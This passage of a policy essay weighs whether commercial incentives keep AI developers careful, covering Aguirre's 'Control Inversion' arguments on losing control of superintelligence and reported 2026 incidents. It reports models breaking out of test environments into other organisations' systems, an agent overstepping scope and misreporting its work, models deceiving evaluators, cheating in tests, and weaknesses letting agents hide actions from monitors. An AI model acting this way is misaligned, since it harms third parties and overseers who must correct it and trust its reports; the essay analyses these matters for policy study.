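A chatbot that invents discounts for a shop's customers probably meets all three conditions. The shop would catch the fault in a trial and refuse to pay until the developer fixed it. Most faults in commercial software are like this, which is why the argument sounds reasonable to people who sell it.

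Loss of control is much harder to notice in advance. Testers can't safely give a model a real opportunity to seize control to see whether it would. They can stage a fake one, but a capable model may recognise that it is fake and behave well for that reason. Aguirre reports that models under evaluation have, in some circumstances, deceived their evaluators about their goals and abilities. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the model is more capable.

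Liability law partly determines how much a developer pays for a catastrophe, but a company can't pay more than it has. The developer's executives would also suffer in a catastrophe that harmed everyone. This gives them some reason to be careful, but less than the total harm warrants, because each of them would bear only a tiny part of it.

Repair may be the weakest of the three at present. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method of training chatbots and later led safety work at the federal testing centre, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that current training produces models that pursue high scores and sometimes cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. A repair that only hides the fault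 is worse than no repair, because buyers lose the evidence that would have made them reject the product.

### Aguirre's "Control Inversion"

Aguirre went further in his November 2025 paper "Control Inversion", arguing that no amount of commercial motivation would help with superintelligence, because people could not control it if development continued on anything like its present course.

He separates control from alignment, which he thinks people often confuse. People control a system if they can direct it even when it is not aligned. He says that meaningful human control requires five properties:

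- **comprehensibility**, so that people can understand what the system is doing and why;
- **goal modification**, so that they can change what it is trying to achieve;
- **behavioural boundaries**, so that it stays within limits they set;
- **decision override**, so that they can reverse its choices;
- **emergency shutdown**, so that they can turn it off.

The last four are roughly what it means to wield a system. Comprehensibility supports the rest, because a person who doesn't understand a decision can't reliably tell whether to override it.

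Aguirre gives three arguments that people could not keep this kind of control over a superintelligence.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* explains why a machine might resist its operators without malice. A sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would collect resources and defend itself against interference, because being stopped would keep it from reaching the objective. People would then be competing with something faster and better at strategy than they are. Aguirre expects them to lose, whatever restrictions they impose at the start.

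**Even a well-meaning system would be too fast and complex to direct.** Aguirre illustrates this with a chief executive whose rapidly growing company runs fifty times faster than she does. A year of the company's business takes about a week of her time. If she sleeps for eight hours, her staff go more than two weeks without her. Even if her staff are entirely loyal, they can't wait for her, so they find ways to make decisions on their own.

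Jack Clark called the comparison "quite persuasive" in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), even though he co-founded Anthropic and so has a professional interest in the opposite conclusion. He wrote that the arguments were getting harder to rebut because problems that Aguirre and others had warned about for years were now appearing in real systems.

**Competition would weaken whatever controls existed.** In his earlier essay, Aguirre describes a manager or military commander whose rivals use AI to make faster and better decisions. The AI's advice is so consistently good that the human ends up only clicking "yes, go ahead". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also describes one way misaligned AI could gain power, in which companies and governments gradually give it control to be more efficient and competitive.

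Aguirre concludes from these arguments that AI will give people less power, and absorb more of it, as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. The first organisation to build a superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all, so winning the race would only determine who introduced it.

### Limited access and other replies

An AI system can be very intelligent and still have little power. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* assumes that a rational AI would try to take over only if it saw a realistic chance of success. Operators can reduce that chance by denying the AI a network connection, money and permission to act without approval. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out, in discussing comparisons with other species, that humans will be able to control much of how they build new intelligent agents and what powers they give them.

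This weakens Aguirre's own comparison of a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Developers start with advantages the fern lacks, comparable to having founded the company, chosen its staff and controlled its bank account, although they could lose those advantages.

But restrictions cost money because they slow the system down. If the slow chief executive insists on signing every payment, her company can spend only as fast as she can read. A superintelligence that waits for human approval at every step loses much of its speed, which is one of the main reasons to want it. A developer therefore has to give up some control to get more usefulness, or the reverse, although the argument from usefulness assumes that the two go together. Aguirre expects competition to determine which one the developer gives up.

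The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, points out that "humans, not AI, are the ones who decide what tasks AI performs." But humans have less control over the steps an agent takes to finish a task, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into another company during a test.

A second AI could also watch the first. The slow chief executive could hire auditors who work as fast as her staff, and AI companies plan something like this, with each generation of models helping to align the next. Aguirre objects that the plan seems circular, since someone has to know that the auditors are trustworthy. This objection is strong if the auditors are also superintelligent, but weaker if the auditor is a modest system that checks a few simple things, such as whether money has left an account.

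Aguirre's earlier essay also appeals to mathematics. It cites the law of requisite variety, formulated by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, which says roughly that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system has ways to vary. If a system can do *D* different things and its controller has *R* different responses, the number of possible outcomes is at least

*D* / *R*.

If a system has a million possible actions and its controller has ten responses, at least 100,000 outcomes remain possible, so the controller can't determine exactly what happens. But this form of the law assumes that one response never produces the same outcome for two different actions. A working off switch violates that assumption, because the system ends up off whatever it was doing. The law is a good reason to doubt that people could manage a superintelligence in detail, but it doesn't show that they couldn't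 stop one. Their ability to stop it depends on whether the switch would keep working against a system with a reason to disable it, which is a question about engineering and strategy.

Other claims of impossibility have similar limits. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that nobody has formally established that people could control a superintelligence. This is a serious gap for anyone who plans to build one, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* concentrates on the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, argues that "complete control" is unattainable but defines it as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. None of Aguirre's five properties requires full predictability, and people can,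 for example, switch off a chess program without being able to predict its moves.

Some theoretical work, however, suggests that a controllable agent is logically possible. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally defines "shutdown instructability", a version of the idea that an AI should follow its overseer's instructions without improperly influencing the overseer. It shows that a system with this property would shut down when it should, preserve people's autonomy and avoid harming its user. But the property is much easier to define than to train into a superintelligence or to verify after training.

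Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects the whole scenario, arguing that intelligence can't be objectively measured or compared, that no process of self-improvement accelerates forever, and that AI systems won't develop goals independent of human direction. Aguirre could accept much of the first two points, because his argument requires only that a system plan faster and better than people and that improvement go well past human ability before it levels off.

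The claim about goals matters more because the contest Aguirre describes requires a system whose goals conflict with people's. Christiano's evidence that models pursue high scores against their developers' wishes suggests that training can produce unwanted goals, although cheating on a test is very different from wanting to rule the world. The comparison with the slow chief executive holds whether or not training produces such goals, because her staff were loyal.

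"Control Inversion" leaves at least four premises unproved:

- that a superintelligence would have goals that conflict with its operators' goals;
- that it could get around limits on its role and access before anyone stopped it;
- that competition would lead developers and users to loosen those limits;
- that engineers won't learn to verify such a system before somebody builds one.

Aguirre partly concedes the last point. He thinks there might in theory be a technical way to keep control, using formally verified systems whose abilities developers would expand slowly and with extreme care. He says this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. His paper is therefore much more convincing as a warning about the current approach than as a proof that control is impossible.

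A flaw in "Control Inversion" would not be nearly enough to save the argument from usefulness. In the worked example, a 1 percent chance of disaster was enough to make a profitable release bad for society. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50 percent if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Even if the true chance were a tenth of that, developers would still have too little commercial reason to be careful.

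### Governments that expect to command it

President Trump told reporters in July 2026 that "whoever wins with AI is going to win", according to Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. Plans for a national race to superintelligence depend on the same idea, that the first country to build it will be able to use it. Aguirre calls this an unstated assumption and thinks it is probably false.

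If no one can control the system, it doesn't matter whether a company or a state owns it, because all five properties of control would be just as hard to achieve. Aguirre adds that if humanity lost control to AI, the American government would lose control of the United States and the Communist Party would lose control of China. Superintelligence would differ from the nuclear arsenal, to which Aschenbrenner compared it, because it could make its own plans and a warhead can't. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for an international ban, makes this contrast in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, writing that superintelligent systems would be agents instead of tools and could overpower a country's security institutions.

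A government has one advantage over a company in the worked example, because it has reason to care about losses that fall on its citizens. If 60 percent of the $2 trillion loss fell on them, a government that counted only their losses would refuse the release. If only 40 percent did, it would go ahead, because it would ignore the damage abroad.

A government in a race would also count the value of winning. If officials thought that being first was worth $1 trillion, the release would appear to have an expected gain of about $980 billion, even after they counted the whole loss. But they should count the $1 trillion only if the winner can control the system. Officials who wrongly expect to control it could therefore take a worse gamble than the company would. Secrecy would make this more likely, since fewer outsiders could point out the mistake.

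Governments can still contribute. Aguirre notes that they have put enormous effort into systems for controlling their most powerful weapons. That experience would help a government demand evidence of control from whoever builds advanced AI, including its own laboratories. Of the plans for a national project, Hastings-Woodhouse's comes closest to requiring such evidence.

### Powerful but limited tools

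Aguirre calls his alternative "Tool AI". In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he sorts systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable but can do only one thing. A small language model is general but neither very capable nor autonomous. He thinks the real danger is a system that ranks high on all three, and he would ban such systems until developers could guarantee their safety.

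The appendices to Keep the Future Human turn this into rules that become stricter with each added property:

| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an officially approved safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
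| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
| Above 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The prohibition in the last row would stand until countries agreed to lift it. Its training limit is a hundred times the threshold in the European law and Anthropic's framework.

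Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions themselves. Where a system acts alone, he wants a guarantee that it will stay within limits, stated as a probability of failure with a reason to believe the number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. For the strongest guarantees, he proposes formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program has some property, such as that a person can always shut it down. They can do this now for fairly short programs and simple properties. He hopes AI will help them do it for much larger programs, but calls this plan very ambitious.

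Aguirre expects such tools to provide most of what people want from AI. Biologists could use them to speed up medical research without handing the research over to AI. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, also thinks there are ways to get benefits of superintelligent AI safely without building superintelligent agents. Aguirre admits that cures for some diseases would take longer, which he considers a real drawback. But he argues that people can still build the more powerful systems later, whereas they might not be able to undo a loss of control.

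This plan combines elements of laissez-faire and state-directed development. Private companies would keep a large industry, and governments would have a veto. The US government would also fund an "Apollo project" to develop secure chips, verification methods and trustworthy software, instead of a Manhattan Project for AGI. Aguirre is also open to public AI laboratories and public ownership of large parts of AI companies.

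Limited tools would still do harm when misused. Aguirre expects more convincing scams, lost jobs and personalised manipulation, and his answer to whether society can manage all this is "a clear...maybe". To keep dangerous tools from criminals, he would restrict the public release of powerful models, since users can usually remove the safeguards. That would sacrifice some of the openness that Narayanan and Kapoor value.

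He also suggests combining several limited components into a larger system that people can monitor. None of the components would be close to AGI, but the whole could be very general and very capable. If it could also act for long periods without supervision, it would have all three properties he wants to keep apart. Regulators would therefore have to assess the assembled system, and reassess it whenever a customer connected something new.

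The plan has become harder to carry out. When Aguirre wrote it in March 2025, autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, and he thought tools were probably manageable if they stayed close to the best systems of the time. Companies have since worked hard to make their models more autonomous. He himself says they expect to earn more from systems that replace workers than from tools that help workers, so few would stop at tools by choice. Someone would need the power to refuse a training run, and in December 2026 no American agency had it.

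## What the incidents and withheld models of 2026 show

As long as no agency can refuse a training run, the company training the model decides whether to stop. Developers stopped several times in 2026. OpenAI withheld one model before any customer had used it, but most pauses came after models under test had reached systems they had no permission to enter.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI designed the model to do complicated jobs with little supervision in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. In internal tests the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,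 said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

OpenAI also wanted the model to be persistent. Agents sometimes give up when a task gets hard, which the company calls "model laziness". GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in this respect. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI did not yet know why the model had got worse at staying in scope, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the company planned to investigate.

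This case supports the argument from usefulness better than any other this year. An agent that misreports its work is a nuisance to the person paying for it, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back, and did so before customers were harmed. The known downside was a modest delay. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October the original launch would have been.

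It is less clear whether OpenAI fixed the fault. The company said its new model follows users' directions more closely when making slides, documents and spreadsheets. But a model can lay out a spreadsheet exactly as instructed and still use a file it had no permission to open.

### Break-ins during testing

In July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models, detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one still in development. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reported that the models left the test environment and reached a limited set of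 Hugging Face's data and several accounts.

OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, but the copies that broke into Hugging Face were ones OpenAI was running in its own test, and no customer took part. Keeping either model off the market would therefore not have protected Hugging Face.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, which it did not name. Its staff found this by reviewing 141,000 test runs, so they had apparently missed at least some of the activity when it happened. KTVU lists a 5 August announcement that Meta's Muse had broken into another company during a test by the security start-up Irregular. On 18 September Google reported that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test. An experimental OpenAI model had meanwhile reached an Australian health database.

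Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the website break-ins have had no significant consequences so far. Readers have to take most of this on trust, because they cannot check losses with organisations that have not been named.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, also found that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, AISI ran the test 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The worst was an attempt to plant harmful code in open-source software.

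The models were not in a form customers can buy, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, and AISI asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". OpenAI says the testers named several systems as out of scope but never told the agents what they could and could not do with their internet access. That makes the agents' conduct look less like defiance, but it does little to reassure the people they targeted, and employers will often give agents unclear instructions too.

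The AISI incident weakens the argument that public control would have prevented the others, because a public body with no product to sell ran that test and still put uninvolved people at risk.

### Pauses and delays

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the months that followed.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its most powerful models | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
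| Anthropic, August | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days later | Poor results in internal tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No specific incident |

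In the first three cases, the developer acted after a model had gained access it shouldn't have had. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause.

#### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model, not GPT-6.1 Astra, consulted a public chatbot when it was supposed to work offline. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). But the automatic stop that OpenAI expected didn't happen, which caused confusion, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. The model did no reported damage. Controlling a system requires being able to stop it, and even a well-staffed laboratory with working alarms was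 slow to do so.

During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack its defences and repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access cut off. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that it had found no route out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out harder routes, and OpenAI accepts that future models may find new ones.

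Outsiders have checked only part of this work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety group, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

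These measures cost money. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it watches, Profile reported. The company also put off its stock-market listing for the year while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

#### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is the only one in the table that followed neither an incident nor a bad test result. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. His two main reasons were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic had reassigned dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving more than 100 others. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by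 January.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race" in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he also mentioned "costly delays" in launching models, and that Anthropic had kept releasing new models in recent months, including updates to its best ones.

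METR had reported a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If so, the company loses as much progress in a six-week delay now as it would have in a twelve-week delay then. But the delay still slows its overall progress little. Anthropic has stopped only one stage of work on one model, and even if it stopped all work for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate.

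Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced a delay in training its latest AI model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence that the market rewards caution, since the shares had fallen the week before and The Business Times described it as a rebound. But it counts against the idea that shareholders punish every delay.

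### The AI Security Institute's test of Astra

On the day OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, AISI published test results for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. In the tests, GPT-6 Astra launched unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, Mint reported.

AISI ran these tests in simulation, so no real system was at risk. The result suggests that the newer model was more likely to overstep than its predecessors, at least in the situations AISI staged. Because those situations were simulated, the result doesn't show how often a customer's copy would attack somebody.

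In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to do things such as make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls in realistic browsing and office environments. Both results can be right, because a model can behave better in an office and worse in a hacking exercise. A developer that looked only at the office results would have concluded that its new model was more obedient. OpenAI seems to recognise this problem, as on 9 September it added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

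OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 25 days before AISI published. It had slowed the release to add safety testing, mainly because of what the model could do in a cyberattack.

A developer may still sell a model that sometimes breaks the rules in tests. In July AISI reported that all five frontier models it had examined for cheating in cybersecurity tests broke the rules in some runs. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 12.6 percent, was already on the market. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, told ABC News that people don't tolerate airline crashes but "do tolerate significant AI failures."

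### Models restricted because of their users

Developers also hold back models that follow instructions well, because malicious people could use them to cause severe harm. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for this reason. OpenAI distinguishes this danger from the danger that a model like Astra could cause severe harm by taking unauthorised action itself. It kept GPT-6.1 Astra in the laboratory because of that second danger.

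In June Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had revealed a potential to disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. The model would find software weaknesses for a criminal as readily as for a bank. Making it more obedient would not reduce this danger and might increase it. Anthropic later limited Mythos 5 to partners in the Glasswing programme. OpenAI similarly kept GPT-6 Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

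Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what other people could do with it, so the restriction is poor evidence that developers hold back systems they can't control. It does show that a company will sometimes give up sales to protect strangers, which the simplest version of the argument from usefulness doesn't predict.

The same model can pose both dangers. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected partners because of what users might do with it, and the model then took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July test. Choosing trustworthy users did not prevent those actions, since AISI is about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could find.

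Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September. The restriction doesn't show whether Google distrusts the model or its customers, so Argon should not count for either side without more evidence.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for all users in June and suspended it within days because of a government order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement, which is reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

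Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*. The order did not require the company to cut off Americans.

Officials worried that someone could bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain hacking-related tasks. Like the restrictions on Mythos, the suspension was a response to the risk of people misusing the model rather than to a model acting against instructions. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm knows of no earlier use of export controls for this purpose.

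Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with new safeguards, after an absence of 19 days (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). This use of "alignment" adds a test of national interest to the word's usual meaning, and it isn't obvious what a model would have to do to pass.

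OpenAI came under pressure too. DW reported that it was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The episode is relevant to Thierer's complaint that voluntary federal review amounts to licensing. Trump signed the order for voluntary checks on 2 June, and ten days later his administration used export controls to take Fable 5, a leading model, off the market. Export controls are a crude substitute for a power to block, because they apply to foreigners rather than to the model itself, and they did not stop Anthropic from training anything. But every developer that agreed to the review in August knew what had happened to Fable 5, and at least some of them had probably thought about it.

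The case gives advocates of state direction mixed support. It shows that Washington can act within days, but also that officials can shut off a product used around the world without publishing their evidence, as free-market writers fear. Without that evidence, the public can't tell whether the safeguards were as weak as officials believed or the problem was narrow, as Anthropic said. If officials were right, the government caught a danger that Anthropic had missed, but if Anthropic was right, millions of people may have lost a useful tool for little reason.

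### What each side infers

Defenders of private development can point out that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra though no one ordered it to. Amodei argues that companies push one another towards better practice, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the policy after a few recruits have done so. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the laboratories would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe, and that the legal liability for damage would be "incredible". He regards the current fears as a distraction and not a reason to regulate.

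Advocates of state control point out that the pauses came only after the break-ins at Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's case. A company that stops training after its model has broken into someone's computers is learning from its mistakes, which has some value, but outsiders have already been harmed. Advocates can also cite concerns inside the companies. On 24 November, Axios reported on conversations with more than two dozen people who knew about internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, some employees said that unreleased models were far more capable than anything on sale and harder to control, and several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

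One option under discussion was to keep future models inside the laboratories. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic told Axios this would not make the models safe. The July incidents prove the company right.

It is also unclear whether the developers are sincere. When Anthropic suggested a coordinated slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead." Anthropic has since delayed a training run, which is more than Giansiracusa seems to have expected. But Anthropic alone chose the length of the delay and will decide when it ends.

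My own reading would be a matter of counting, except that nobody outside the companies can count.

Almost everything known about these cases comes from the developers, who decide what to disclose and when. Google reported its three break-ins about four months late, and only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but the public knows of only a handful of incidents. Transluce, a research laboratory, found attempts to hack a Canadian government website that resembled the work of OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently attribute them. Inc. Russia notes that outsiders cannot independently assess the dangers employees describe because the unreleased models are closed.

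The gaps could make developers look either more or less careful than they are. A company has more reason to announce that it withheld a model for safety than that it released one despite bad results. But it may also drop weak or hard-to-control models without saying so. Measuring how often developers hold back systems they can't direct would require a list of every model that failed a developer's tests, including the ones it went on to sell.

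## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over who decides on use

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it doubted its own model. The Pentagon had few complaints about how Anthropic's model, Claude, performed, but it fell out with the company in early 2026 because Anthropic would not let the military use Claude in two ways.

### From contract to ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed history of the government's dealings with Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms were looser than an ordinary customer's and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always ruled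 out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which AI alone would decide to kill someone. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both limits were in force.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

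Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

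Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Claude supported American military operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, when Anthropic received the letter, the Pentagon's Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," which suggests he did not consider Anthropic a saboteur.

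### The Defense Production Act and the supply-chain designation

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. The act gives defence orders priority, but Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the Pentagon without delay and objected to two uses of it. Commerce Department rules under the act generally let a company turn down a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were regular terms. The government could have answered that the company negotiated its military terms separately and had already offered to change most of them.

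The limits existed only in the contract, so an order to drop them would have required no engineering. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do. If Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse requests that broke the limits, the government would have had to order a new model, which is a much bigger demand than asking a company to serve it first.

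Hegseth's two threats are also hard to reconcile, because the act is for suppliers the country needs and the designation is for suppliers that endanger it. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. It would be odd to force a suspected saboteur to deliver more software, even though a country can depend on a supplier it distrusts.

The designation keeps a company's products out of certain government contracts, including when another contractor has built them into its own product. The Pentagon issued it under two laws that define a supply-chain risk differently, as lawyers explain in Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

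| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or subvert a national-security system, or maliciously add unwanted functions | Sabotage or manipulate a product, add unwanted functions or extract data |
| Who ruled | Judge Lin in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
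| Result | Designation unlawful and permanently blocked | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

Neither designation went as far as Hegseth's announcement of 27 February, which would have barred a shipbuilder with a navy contract from using Claude even for its payroll. The government conceded in court that it had no statutory basis for this part of his order.

### The split rulings

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government in August. Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a copy of Claude once the military had installed it, and the government dropped the claim. Officials' remaining argument was that they didn't trust the company, largely because it had criticised them in the press. Lin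 concluded that they had punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects, and had given it no fair chance to respond. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, even though it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. In the later ruling, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. It cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's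 statement that a possible military operation would break its terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 law as requiring malicious intent.

Lin gave similar evidence little weight. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. She also described an Anthropic executive asking a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, which is probably the other incident. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Her account makes both incidents look minor, but the appeals court had the easier question of whether the worry was reasonable, which it could be even if the incidents were minor.

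The two courts could reach opposite results without disagreeing about the law, because "any person" covers more suppliers than "adversary". But they disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The appeals court held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, while Lin held that it acted because the company publicly criticised the government.

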